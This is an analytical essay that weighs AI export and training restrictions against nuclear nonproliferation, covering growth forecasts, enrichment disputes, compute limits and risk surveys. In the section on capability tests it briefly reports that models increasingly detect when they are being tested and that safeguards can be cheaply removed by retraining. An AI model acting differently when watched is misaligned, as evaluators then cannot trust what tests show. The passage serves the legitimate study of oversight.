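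Some states may even be better off without the bomb. Argentina and Brazil both had secretive nuclear programmes in the 1980s, and each had reason to worry about the other's. They opened their facilities to each other's inspectors in the early 1990s and avoided an arms race that neither could easily afford. Robichaud credits nuclear-weapon-free zones with a similar effect, because they let neighbours show one another that they are not seeking the bomb. All 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean belong to the first such zone.

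### Ukraine, Libya and Iran

A state without the bomb may lose security, and people who think this loss is large usually cite the same three countries. How much safer the bomb would have made a state is a separate question from whether fear of attack would justify acquiring it.

When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 of its strategic warheads were in Ukraine, more than Britain, France and China had combined. Ukraine sent them to Russia for dismantling in return for assurances about its borders, American aid and fuel for its reactors. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep a nuclear deterrent because Russia might one day try to reconquer it. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022, which has killed or wounded hundreds of thousands of people. If keeping the warheads would have prevented this, giving them up was one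 of the most damaging decisions any modern state has made.

Historians who doubt this point out that Ukraine had the warheads on its soil but could not launch them, because Moscow kept the codes. Ukrainian engineers might have bypassed the codes in time, but they would then have needed an industry to maintain the warheads while the economy was collapsing and both Washington and Moscow were determined to disarm the country. Russia might have attacked in the 1990s to stop them. Even a working deterrent might not have prevented a limited seizure of territory, just as Russia's arsenal did not stop Ukrainian troops from occupying part of its Kursk region in 2024. So Ukraine gave up a chance of a deterrent. Nobody can say with confidence how good that chance was, but even a small chance of preventing the invasion would have been worth a lot.

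Libya is a weaker case. Muammar Gaddafi gave up a secret weapons programme in 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him. North Korean officials said Libya had been tricked into disarming, and they have cited the case ever since. NATO would have been much more hesitant to bomb a country with nuclear weapons, but Libya had no bomb and was years from making one, with much of its equipment still in crates. Disarming freed it from sanctions and brought back foreign investment. A bomb would also have been of little use against an uprising in Libya's own cities. If it had kept NATO out, it would mainly have helped a dictator whose forces were advancing on the rebels. Gaddafi's government clearly lost something, but whether Libyans did depends on how one compares his rule with the civil wars that followed.

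Iran joined the NPT and never built a bomb, but it enriched uranium to 60 per cent, far above what power reactors use and close to weapons grade. American intelligence agencies reported in March 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites that June and went to war with it again on 28 February 2026. Iran's partial restraint did not protect it, and people who think it should have built the bomb point out that nobody has bombed North Korea.

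The opposing view is that Iran was attacked because it had come close to getting the bomb. It was in what Nye calls the valley of vulnerability, alarming its enemies without being able to deter them. Dozens of countries that enrich no uranium have never faced such an attack. North Korea is also an imperfect comparison, because its artillery could devastate Seoul long before it had a nuclear weapon. Robichaud, writing before the strikes, thought a more patient Iran might already have got the bomb while keeping within the rules. If the opposing view is right, the case shows that a half-finished programme is dangerous, which is a reason either to finish it quickly or not to start.

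The war has also harmed countries that had no part in it. In June 2026 the World Bank (2026) forecast global growth of 2.5 per cent for the year, down from 2.9 per cent in 2025, and blamed the conflict for higher energy prices, inflation and borrowing costs. According to Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026), the bank thought growth could fall to 1.3 per cent if the effects lasted long enough to disrupt financial markets. To the extent that the war was meant to prevent an Iranian bomb, these losses result from enforcing nonproliferation, and a comparison that counted only what Iran lost by going without the weapon would omit them.

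These three cases are also a biased sample. More than 180 states have no nuclear weapons, and people remember the ones that met with disaster. Uruguay and Botswana, which face no serious enemy, lose almost nothing by going without them, while Ukraine may have lost an enormous amount, so an average would not describe either situation.

### Why forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ so much

Economists often estimate what AI will add to productivity by multiplying the share of work that AI could do, the share of that work it would be profitable to hand over, and the labour costs this would save. They then adjust for labour making up only a little more than half of total costs. For the United States, Daron Acemoglu puts the three figures at 20, 23 and 27 per cent, which yields a productivity gain of about 0.7 per cent over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel use 60, 50 and 40 per cent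 and get 6.8 per cent. Both estimates use the same method, so the tenfold gap comes entirely from their assumptions about the technology and how companies will use it.

Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, estimate the effects on poorer countries too. They begin with a productivity gain for one benchmark country and adjust it for each region:

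gain = benchmark gain × relative exposure × relative preparedness × access

Exposure is the share of workers in jobs that AI could affect most. Preparedness combines digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Access measures whether a region can get the chips, data and other technology it needs. Cerutti and colleagues then put the results into a model of the world economy that includes trade and investment. With full access for everyone, they expect AI to raise output after ten years by these amounts:

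| Region | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| Other advanced economies | 1.6% | 4.7% |
| European Union and Switzerland | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| China | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| Emerging economies in Asia and the former Soviet Union | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Low-income countries | 0.9% | 2.7% |

These are totals for the decade, so the high estimate for low-income countries comes to less than 0.3 per cent a year. That is about the share of output that Pakistan spends on its nuclear weapons.

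Cerutti and colleagues also model a scenario close to a regime of denial, in which geopolitical rivalry and export restrictions halve the productivity gains from AI in low-income countries and in every emerging economy except China. Under the high estimates, output in these countries is about 1 percentage point lower after ten years than it would have been with full access. Emerging economies lose more than the poorest countries because they could have made better use of the technology. This supports the view that India and Brazil have stronger grounds for complaint than Malawi. But a loss of 1 per cent over a decade is much smaller than the catastrophe that critics of restriction describe.

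Other institutions also expect the gains to be smaller in poorer countries. *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues, 2025), written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), cites forecasts of almost zero to 1.5 percentage points of extra annual growth for the United States, and figures as low as 0.05 to 0.3 points for the countries least ready to adopt AI. Those countries have fewer office jobs, and many of their people lack electricity, internet access or basic schooling. Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements compared 16 industries in 56 economies and concluded that generative AI would help advanced economies more in the short run.

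In the World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026), Ayhan Kose and Kersten Stamm report estimates that AI could add between 0.07 and about 1 percentage point a year to productivity growth. Electricity may have added 0.9 points a year in Europe once it was widely used, and information technology about 0.5 points in the United States. In their most optimistic scenario, productivity everywhere grows as fast as it did in the best decade on record, at 2.7 per cent a year instead of 0.8. They regard equal gains for rich and poor countries as an upper bound. On the most optimistic assumptions in the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, AI raises potential growth in the 2020s from 1.2 to 3.6 per cent a year in advanced economies, but only from 4.1 to 4.9 per cent in emerging and developing ones.

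According to PM Global's *New UNDP report warns AI could widen global inequality*, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) thinks AI could add around 2 percentage points a year to growth in Asia and the Pacific if governments use it responsibly. That is several times the IMF's estimate for emerging Asia. But UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* reports that about two in three people use AI tools in some rich economies, compared with about one in twenty in many low-income countries.

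All these figures could be too low. Many of the experiments behind them tested models from 2022 to 2024, and the usual measures of exposure take the tasks in each job as fixed, so they reveal little about AI that can run long projects or make scientific discoveries. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, think much larger effects are possible because AI may one day replace labour very cheaply. In a 2023 review of the arguments, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu found it plausible that such systems could speed up world growth about tenfold, to something like 30 per cent a year, though they did not think anyone should be confident of this. AI workers could build more AI workers, so growth would no longer depend on the supply of people. But growth could still be slowed by shortages of energy or materials, regulation, or a few tasks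 that only humans can do.

National output is also a poor measure of some losses. A cheap tool that screens chest X-rays for tuberculosis may add little to output and still save many lives in a country with hardly any radiologists. The number of lives such tools would save is largely unknown. The World Bank found that only 0.2 per cent of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care, so claims that denial would cause millions of deaths are mostly extrapolation.

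AI used elsewhere still disrupts a country that goes without it. The World Bank reports that generative AI has cut monthly job listings in South Asia by about 20 per cent in the white-collar occupations it can most easily replace. Overall hiring slowed most at multinational companies, which can easily move automated work across borders. The forecasts compare a world with AI to a world without it, but an excluded state would still live in a world with AI and would get only some of the benefits.

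### Using AI without building it

None of these forecasts estimates what a country would lose if it could use frontier AI but not build it. The IMF's main scenario gives every region full access, although most of the countries covered have no frontier developer. Their gains come from companies and governments using the technology. If only these gains are counted, Kenya would lose almost nothing under a rule that stopped it from training frontier models but did not restrict its access to them.

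Historical evidence supports counting this way. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the balance of economic power in earlier industrial revolutions depended more on how widely general-purpose technologies spread through each country's economy than on which country dominated new industries. Many historians emphasize dominance of new industries, such as Germany's lead in chemicals in the late nineteenth century. But the United States overtook Britain, and stayed ahead of Germany, largely because its factories adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries, which they could do because the country trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s, but American companies in other industries made better use of computers, and Japan never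 caught up.

The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn traced fifteen technologies through 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and differences in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person. William Nordhaus calculated that American innovators in the second half of the twentieth century kept only about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations, and almost all the rest went to consumers through lower prices.

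The World Bank now gives governments similar advice. In the bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), chief economist Indermit Gill says that developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit. The bank advises them to adopt existing tools first, then adapt them to local conditions, and only later try to advance the frontier. Of about 3,600 AI start-ups in low- and middle-income countries, 84 per cent already adapt existing technology for businesses or consumers. Fewer than 1 per cent do work such as building foundation models, the large general models on which other products run. Nearly all of these companies would therefore fall outside a ban on frontier training.

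However, Ding's cases do not show what happens under a ban. Nobody forbade Americans to design machine tools, and they eventually made some of the best in the world. The adopters who did well were free to copy, alter and improve what they adopted. Adapting AI may need similar freedom. The World Bank warns that importing AI tools is not enough, because countries have to fit them to local languages, data and institutions. A state that can download a model and retrain it on Swahili medical records can do much more of this than a state that may only send questions to a company in California.

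Those who think building matters also argue that AI profits will be unusually concentrated. The World Bank finds that developing countries supply about a third of the world's exports of AI-related goods, but that a few firms capture most of the value. It expects this concentration to ease as the technology matures. Nordhaus's 2 per cent may not apply to AI that replaces workers. If a Ghanaian insurance company replaces its clerks with an American company's model, money it used to pay them leaves the country. Lower prices may make up for this, but perhaps not if only two or three companies sell such models. The IMF's model has no foreign ownership, so it leaves out the profits that foreign owners would take home.

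Lost skills may be harder for a country to recover than lost profits. Engineers who have trained large models can start companies, advise ministries and teach students, and they tend to move to wherever the work is. The share of job advertisements that ask for AI skills is already more than five times as high in rich countries as in middle-income ones. Ding argues, though, that a country's success depends more on a broad supply of competent engineers than on a few brilliant ones. A ban on frontier training would do little harm to most competent engineers, as long as they could still study and modify existing models.

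Dependence on foreign suppliers is probably the most serious objection. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use access to pressure weaker ones, and the American cut-off of June 2026 showed how quickly a government can withdraw it. *An Open Door*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends open models, which anyone can download and modify, as a cheaper alternative to building one's own. A supplier cannot easily withdraw these. But the World Bank notes that the share of leading new models released openly has fallen steadily since 2020, and warns that today's favourable conditions may not last. The ability to build its own models gives a country a fallback, even if it never builds any, and a ban on building would take that away.

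### A year behind and ten years without

Suppose that AI adds 1.5 percentage points a year to growth, the top of the OECD's range for the United States and well above most estimates for poorer countries. An excluded state that always gets the technology 12 months late misses one year of this extra growth. Its income is therefore about 1.5 per cent lower than it would have been (1 − 1/1.015, leaving out other sources of growth). The gap stays the same each year because the state keeps receiving what others had a year earlier. If its economy normally grows by 3 per cent a year, it is about six months behind where it would have been.

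A state cut off from AI altogether misses the extra growth every year. After ten years its income is 1 − 1/1.015¹⁰, or about 14 per cent, lower than it would have been with AI, and the loss keeps growing for as long as the ban lasts. For a middle-income country, this could mean spending much less on schools, hospitals and pensions than it could otherwise have afforded.

Both results depend heavily on the assumed rate:

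| Growth that AI adds each year | Loss if 12 months behind | Loss after ten years without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 points (Acemoglu's estimate for the United States) | 0.07% | 0.7% |
| 0.3 points (a country poorly prepared for AI) | 0.3% | 3% |
| 1.5 points (top of the OECD's range for the United States) | 1.5% | 14% |
| 27 points (explosive growth) | 21% | 91% |

At the lowest rate, a ten-year complete ban costs a state less than a one-year delay at the rate of 1.5 points. Someone who agrees with Acemoglu about AI should therefore find even a harsh restriction fairly cheap, at least in income. Under explosive growth, a one-year delay costs about a fifth of income, and a state cut off for ten years would have less than a tenth of the income it could have had. No large country has ever fallen so far behind its rivals in a decade, and the military consequences might be worse than the economic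 ones. Such growth would also require AI far more capable than today's, and the dangers would be greatest with AI that capable, so any defence of restriction has to weigh these dangers together with the losses.

The moral objection to denial therefore varies greatly with what a regime forbids. At ordinary growth rates, a state kept 12 months behind loses more than most states lose by going without the bomb, but little enough that other countries could compensate it. Ten years without any AI would gravely harm a country's people, a far greater loss than a typical member accepts under the NPT.

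The loss from a ban on building AI, but not on using it, is the hardest of these to estimate. If access to foreign models were certain, a state would mainly lose some profits and skills. But access isn't certain, and a state barred from building its own models has no protection if its suppliers cut it off. Suppose it faces a one in five chance of losing all access for ten years, again with AI adding 1.5 percentage points a year to growth. Its expected loss by the end of that time is a fifth of 14 per cent, or nearly 3 per cent of income, about twice the loss from staying a year behind.

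## Whether the dangerous part can be restricted without the useful part

A country would lose much less from AI restrictions if they covered only the dangerous part of the technology. People who hope for this often compare AI to nuclear fuel rather than the bomb, as Patel did when he told Huang that chips were like enriched uranium. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) set out the comparison step by step in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Mines produce uranium, and enrichment plants turn it into reactor fuel or bomb material. Factories produce chips, and developers use them to train models that may be harmless or dangerous. Both processes are slow and expensive, and inspectors could in principle monitor them. They acknowledge that the match is inexact, because a chip does the processing and so resembles a centrifuge more than a lump of uranium.

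Making nuclear fuel is a fairer comparison for AI than the bomb is, since it is useful and lawful as well as dangerous. But the comparison is less helpful to advocates of restriction, because most governments accept that most countries should not have the bomb, while they have argued for decades over who may make the fuel.

### Enrichment and reprocessing

Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction in most reactors and in uranium bombs. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical but slightly heavier. To separate them, an enrichment plant turns the uranium into a gas and spins it in centrifuges. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall, so the gas near the centre becomes richer in uranium-235. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so the plant passes it through a long series of them.

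Suppose a plant starts with 1,000 uranium atoms, 7 of them uranium-235, and keeps all 7 while discarding the others. The table shows how many atoms are left at each level of enrichment. The last column shows what share of the work needed to reach bomb grade the plant has done by that level, using the industry's standard measure of effort and allowing for a realistic amount of waste.

| Uranium-235 | Typical use | Atoms left | Share of the work done |
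|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | Fuel for a few types of reactor | 1,000 | None |
| 5% | Fuel for most power reactors | 140 | About two-thirds |
| 20% | Fuel for some research reactors | 35 | About nine-tenths |
| 90% | Efficient bombs | 8 | All |

A plant that makes ordinary reactor fuel has already done most of the enrichment work for a bomb. To enrich the uranium further, its operators only have to rearrange the centrifuges or feed the product through again. Iran's stock of 60 per cent enriched uranium alarmed its enemies because almost all of the enrichment work for a bomb was complete.

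Plutonium offers another route to a bomb. When uranium fuel sits in a reactor, some of the uranium-238 turns into plutonium. The spent fuel is too radioactive to handle for at least a century, which makes the plutonium hard to get at without a reprocessing plant. The plant chops up the fuel behind heavy shielding, dissolves it and separates out the plutonium. The owner can then mix the plutonium into new reactor fuel, as France does, or make a bomb. *Nuclear Power and Nuclear Bombs* (Lovins, Lovins and Ross, 1980) suggests that making the bomb might take only days or hours, so other countries would have no time to respond even if they noticed at once.

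### The quarrel over Article IV

Article IV of the NPT affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy but does not mention enrichment or reprocessing. Governments that want their own plants think the right covers the whole fuel cycle. Lovins and colleagues preferred a narrower reading, because Article IV is subject to Article I's ban on helping other states get the bomb, and selling a country a plant that yields pure bomb material could easily count as help. They also thought that what developing countries needed was energy, and that suppliers could keep the bargain by helping them save fuel and use solar power.

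In practice, few non-nuclear states make their own fuel. When Tannenwald wrote in 2013, Germany, the Netherlands, Brazil, Argentina, Japan and Iran enriched uranium, and only Japan reprocessed spent fuel. The United States has tried to keep the list short. In 2009 it agreed to supply the United Arab Emirates with nuclear technology, and the Emirates promised never to enrich or reprocess on their own soil. Opponents of proliferation called this the "gold standard" for later agreements.

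Supporters of this approach also proposed international fuel banks, so that a country without enrichment plants would not have to fear losing its fuel supply for political reasons. The IAEA has kept such a reserve in Kazakhstan since 2019. An AI equivalent might be an international body that held copies of frontier models and ran them for any country whose supplier had withdrawn access. But a model, unlike stored uranium, can become outdated within months, so companies would have to keep handing over their newest models, which they would have strong commercial reasons to resist.

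Fuel banks did not satisfy everyone. Iran complained of "nuclear apartheid", and many less hostile governments shared the feeling. In 2010 Argentina's president, Cristina Kirchner, announced that the country would reopen a closed enrichment plant and recover "a right that we should never have renounced". South Korea wanted to become a major nuclear exporter and resented an American ban on enrichment and reprocessing that did not apply to Japan. When talks stalled in 2013, South Korea's leading newspaper nicknamed the American negotiator the "non-proliferation Taliban".

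These governments lost little under the rule, because they could buy fuel abroad. They objected mainly to depending on suppliers and to having fewer rights than others. A comparable rule for AI would raise the same complaints and probably cause a larger material loss.

The United States has since become less consistent. In July 2026 it announced a nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia. Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) reports that the agreement opens a path to Saudi enrichment of up to 20 per cent, possibly with American technology. The agreement does not require Saudi Arabia to accept the IAEA's additional protocol, although Saudi officials have threatened to match any Iranian bomb. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) expects the agreement to come into force this month, but enrichment will depend on a two-year study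 of whether it makes economic sense. The Emirates' own agreement entitles them to terms as favourable as those given to other non-nuclear states in the region, so they may not remain bound by the "gold standard" either.

South Koreans noticed the contrast. The Korea Times editorial *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) points out that South Korea runs 26 reactors and accepted the additional protocol in 2004, yet still needs American permission to enrich. The editorial is too generous in calling South Korea's compliance consistent, because in 2004 the government admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny quantity of uranium. Even so, the comparison with Saudi Arabia is embarrassing for Washington. Park (2026), in *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines*, reports that formal talks opened in June on carrying out agreements from the previous year's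 presidential summit, which include wider South Korean rights over fuel.

Iran has not conceded either, despite two rounds of bombing. AFP's *Iran insists on nuclear enrichment under any deal with US* reported in June 2026 that Iran wanted any final peace agreement to include its right to enrich uranium and keep its enriched material. The uranium was still an obstacle in October, according to Dominican Republic Post's *Iran’s enriched uranium re-emerges as point of contention in US talks* (2026).

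Together, these decisions are a poor precedent for AI because it is hard to find a rule that forbids enrichment in South Korea and offers it to Saudi Arabia, though American officials might defend each decision on its own facts. The treaty is a better guide. It allows every party to have peaceful nuclear technology if it accepts inspection, which supports placing conditions on frontier AI much more than it supports a closed list of countries that may build it.

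### Whether nuclear technology has a clear line

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, argue that nuclear technology has "hard lines between peaceful and military use" and that AI has nothing comparable. A country can run power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium. But an AI model that helps scientists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin, and one that writes a company's mass emails could write disinformation just as easily.

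Bomb-grade enrichment and reprocessing both have peaceful uses. France reprocesses fuel for its power stations, and research reactors in many countries have run on bomb-grade uranium. The claim that these processes have no peaceful purpose therefore overstates how easily the dangerous part of nuclear technology can be restricted without the useful part.

Lovins and colleagues went much further in 1980, arguing that the line hardly existed. Engineers at Oak Ridge, an American government laboratory, had designed a crude reprocessing plant that a country might build in about a year and that could allegedly separate a bomb's worth of plutonium every week. The nuclear industry replied that plutonium from power reactors made weak and unreliable bombs, but Lovins and colleagues cited an analysis finding that a good designer could overcome these problems. Inspectors could not measure the material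 at a large plant precisely enough to rule out the theft of many bombs' worth a year. A state could obey every rule and still be closer to a working bomb than the United States was in 1947.

They worried most that nuclear power gives bomb-makers an innocent excuse. While the industry exists, a government that buys centrifuges can say it wants electricity. Without nuclear power, the same purchase would be strong evidence of a weapons programme. They therefore recommended giving up nuclear power altogether. They thought little would be lost, because the industry was already collapsing and other ways of replacing oil were cheaper.

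The industry did not collapse, and their claim that nuclear power inevitably leads to proliferation looks too strong. Most countries with power reactors have no nuclear weapons, and Pakistan and North Korea are the only states to have joined the present nuclear powers since 1980. But the long dispute over whether Iran's centrifuges were for fuel or for bombs is what they warned about. Most countries seem to have kept civilian nuclear power separate from weapons because their governments chose to and inspectors were watching, even though the technology would have let many of them build bombs.

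A country can stop enriching uranium far short of bomb grade and keep all of its electricity, because a typical power reactor runs well on uranium enriched to 5 per cent and its owners would gain nothing by using 90 per cent. This is a great advantage over restricting AI, where usefulness and danger tend to rise together. A model good enough to discover new medicines can probably also provide a good deal of information about poisons, and a less capable one would be safer mainly because it was less useful to everybody. Nobody has found a level of general ability that provides most of the benefits without most of the dangers.

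### A supercomputer for the monsoon

The United States has tried to restrict a general-purpose machine without losing its benefits. In the 1980s India wanted to buy a supercomputer from Cray Research, an American company, to forecast the summer monsoon. *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*, a December 1986 article in The Christian Science Monitor, describes a machine that could predict the weather or design nuclear weapons. According to The Cairo Review, the Pentagon opposed the sale because India had a nuclear weapons programme and close ties to the Soviet Union.

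The United States and India settled on a weaker computer with conditions on its use. The Los Angeles Times article *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* reported that India had first asked for a dual-processor model, the XMP-24, and that no non-Western country had ever bought such an advanced computer from the United States. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that the computer stood in a weather centre in New Delhi under direct American security until 1994, and that the United States barred its use for nuclear and space research.

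The conditions preserved much of the benefit, since India got a machine for forecasting, but they did less to prevent military research. India's main nuclear research centre and a defence research group responded by building their own supercomputers, and American companies were soon selling India machines faster than the Cray. According to *Made in America*, by the Wisconsin Project, a group that campaigns against proliferation, IBM supplied one in 1994 to an Indian institute with links to missile research. By 1997 it could perform 5.8 billion operations per second, far fewer than a modern smartphone can.

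American officials also did not know exactly what they were trying to prevent. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that the government had relaxed its controls on high-performance computers in 1996 without first identifying how countries such as India and Pakistan could use the computers militarily. India had exploded its first nuclear device in 1974 with much less computing power, so the restrictions on selling it Cray supercomputers probably never kept it from building a bomb. They may have slowed its work on more advanced weapons, but it is hard to say by how much.

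The Cray case supports supervising access to a powerful machine more than it supports refusing to sell one. Guards could watch the Cray because it was a single computer in a single building. Governments could supervise a large data centre in a similar way, but not a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

### A limit on training compute

Most proposals to restrict AI, including MIRI's draft treaty, would limit training runs by the amount of computation they use. Regulators can measure computation, and large runs are hard to hide.

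Such a limit applies regardless of a model's purpose. It would stop a government from training a large model to attack power grids, but also from training one to teach children in Hindi or search for new antibiotics. The MIRI draft's exemption for narrow tools would allow many useful applications, but a health ministry that wanted one system to read scans, summarise research and answer nurses' questions would need something more general.

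Small models can also be dangerous. Sastry and colleagues warn about specialised systems that need little computation, and the software that proposed 40,000 toxic molecules was nothing like a frontier model. As algorithms improved, more general-purpose systems would also gradually fall below the computing limit. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing such thresholds at least once a year. But each time regulators lowered the limit to cover more efficient models, they would also cover smaller and more ordinary projects, eventually including those at universities and hospitals.

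A compute limit also does nothing about models that already exist. Sastry and colleagues point out that compute differs from uranium in this respect. Someone who steals a bomb design still has to obtain uranium or plutonium, whereas someone who obtains a model's weights has the product of the whole training run and needs far less computing power to use the model than it took to train it.

### Tests for dangerous abilities

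Regulators could instead test finished models and restrict only those with dangerous abilities, such as guiding an amateur through making a nerve agent. An excluded state could then train models as large as it liked, provided they passed. These tests would measure what people fear more directly than a count of operations does.

Many dangerous abilities are also useful. Programmers need models that find security flaws before criminals do, so that they can fix them. Drug companies need software that predicts whether a molecule is poisonous, so that they can avoid giving it to patients. A country denied such models might become easier to attack, especially if its enemies had them.

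It is also very hard to show that a model lacks an ability. An inspector who measures a uranium sample at 4 per cent enrichment knows it is not bomb grade, but if a model fails to explain how to make a nerve agent, the testers may have asked in the wrong way. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what an AI system can do, and that models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. Further training can also change the result. Klyman and Piliero say that anyone with access to a model's training can remove its safeguards cheaply and add dangerous data.

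Scher would use tests mainly as a warning. If a company's new model were much better than its declared research and computing power could explain, inspectors would have a reason to investigate. This seems sensible, but it cannot help with a model whose existence is secret. Testing may also come too late for a system that would be dangerous just to run, because somebody has to build it before anyone can test it.

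### Rules about use

Klyman and Piliero would focus mainly on rules about what people do with AI. They cite the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the United States and the Soviet Union kept their navies but limited dangerous manoeuvres, and a 2015 promise by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks. They suggest a similar promise to limit the use of AI in influence operations. They would also make governments answerable for what their companies do, as the Outer Space Treaty does, and have companies assess the risks of advanced systems before releasing them.

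Restricting only the dangerous part burdens excluded states far less than any other approach. India could train any model it could afford, and the rules would hardly affect its hospitals and businesses. Some legitimate work would suffer, since scientists who study toxins and engineers who test networks by attacking them do much of what the rules would forbid. But governments could license them individually, as they already license people who handle dangerous pathogens.

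Rules about use work best on governments that expect to deal with one another for a long time. They do little to deter terrorists, and even governments break them. American officials accused China of violating its 2015 promise not to steal trade secrets by hacking within a few years of making it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons but let states keep them, and Iraq, which had joined, used them against Iran in the 1980s. Governments later agreed to ban the weapons themselves. Rules about use also offer little protection against an AI system that nobody can control, because its owners may intend no harm.

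A company that runs its own model can enforce the rules more strictly, by watching for dangerous requests and refusing them. This resembles the American supervision of the Cray. Such monitoring would still allow most useful work, but the customer would have to trust the company to keep the service running and not to misuse what it learned from the requests. A government might reasonably refuse to send its medical records or military plans to a foreign supplier on those terms.

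### Limits on research and the "born secret" rule

MIRI's draft would also restrict research that makes general AI systems more capable. Scher's 2026 paper examines how governments might enforce this but leaves open exactly which research they should ban.

The hardest part would be finding small experiments. Scher cites an analysis which found that researchers had developed about half of the methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Nobody knows how to find every group of chips that small. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips and become easier to detect. Even so, AI systems are taking over more of the research, and they are much easier to copy and hide than human scientists are to recruit and hide.

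Scher lists 28 possible ways to enforce the ban, including rewards for whistleblowers, surveillance of researchers' computers and sting operations. Scher speculatively estimates that making the research illegal might reduce the effort that goes into it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, which would slow progress considerably. But Scher acknowledges that governments could abuse some of these powers to suppress legitimate research or political opponents. The risk would be greatest in countries with weak courts.

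The United States has a precedent for restricting knowledge. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out without government documents. In 1979 the government used the act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that its author had pieced together largely from public sources. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information.

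The nuclear secrecy rule is a weak precedent for AI. It covers a narrow subject that few people outside weapons laboratories need to know about, and the state still controls uranium and plutonium if the secret gets out. But the methods that make AI more capable also make ordinary commercial models cheaper and better. A secrecy rule for AI would let companies that already knew these methods keep their advantage, because newcomers could not read about them or rediscover them.

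Countries with few chips might lose the most from AI restrictions. A method that cuts the cost of training by 90% might be the only way for a university in Nairobi to afford a useful model, but it would look like a dangerous loophole to an inspector enforcing a compute limit.

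## How likely the catastrophe must be, and how much restriction must reduce it

Every known restriction that would reduce the dangers of AI would also remove some of its benefits. Whether that loss is justified depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much the restriction would lower that likelihood.

In August 1945 two atomic bombs killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so no forecast is needed to show that a nuclear weapon can destroy a city. AI has caused no disaster on that scale, and the argument that it might do so relies on forecasts, tests and a few incidents.

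Nobody has measured how likely new nuclear states are to use the bomb, either. Finke cites President Kennedy's reported estimate that the Cuban missile crisis had at least a one in three chance of ending in nuclear war, but this was a guess by one of the people involved. Governments signed the NPT knowing what the weapon could do but only guessing how likely it was to be used. With AI, the probability of catastrophe is also uncertain, and experts disagree about whether and how the technology could kill on that scale.

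### What the surveys found

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a May and June 2026 survey of a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. The median expert saw a 2 per cent chance that AI causes such a catastrophe by 2100 if it progresses slowly until 2030 and remains a capable assistant, and a 10 per cent chance if it progresses rapidly and can match the best humans at mental and physical work. The experts thought smaller disasters much more likely, with a 62 per cent chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

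*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 272 experts on 24 risks over the next five years. The experts gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 without new safeguards, compared with the panel's 1 per cent for the same year under rapid progress. Much of the gap probably comes from the survey's definition of a catastrophe, which could mean a million deaths but also $100 billion in losses, roughly what Hurricane Katrina cost. The experts also rated only the risks they specialised in, and specialists may overestimate the risks they study.

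Older surveys vary just as widely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5 per cent for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The mean was 16.2 per cent, so a minority must have given very high figures. The audience at a Harvard event on the subject averaged 50.5 per cent before anyone had spoken, which mostly shows how much the answer depends on who is asked. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project involving 22 people who disagreed. The concerned experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent and the sceptics at 0.12 per cent. With estimates this far apart, the two groups could disagree about whether the same restriction is essential or almost pointless.

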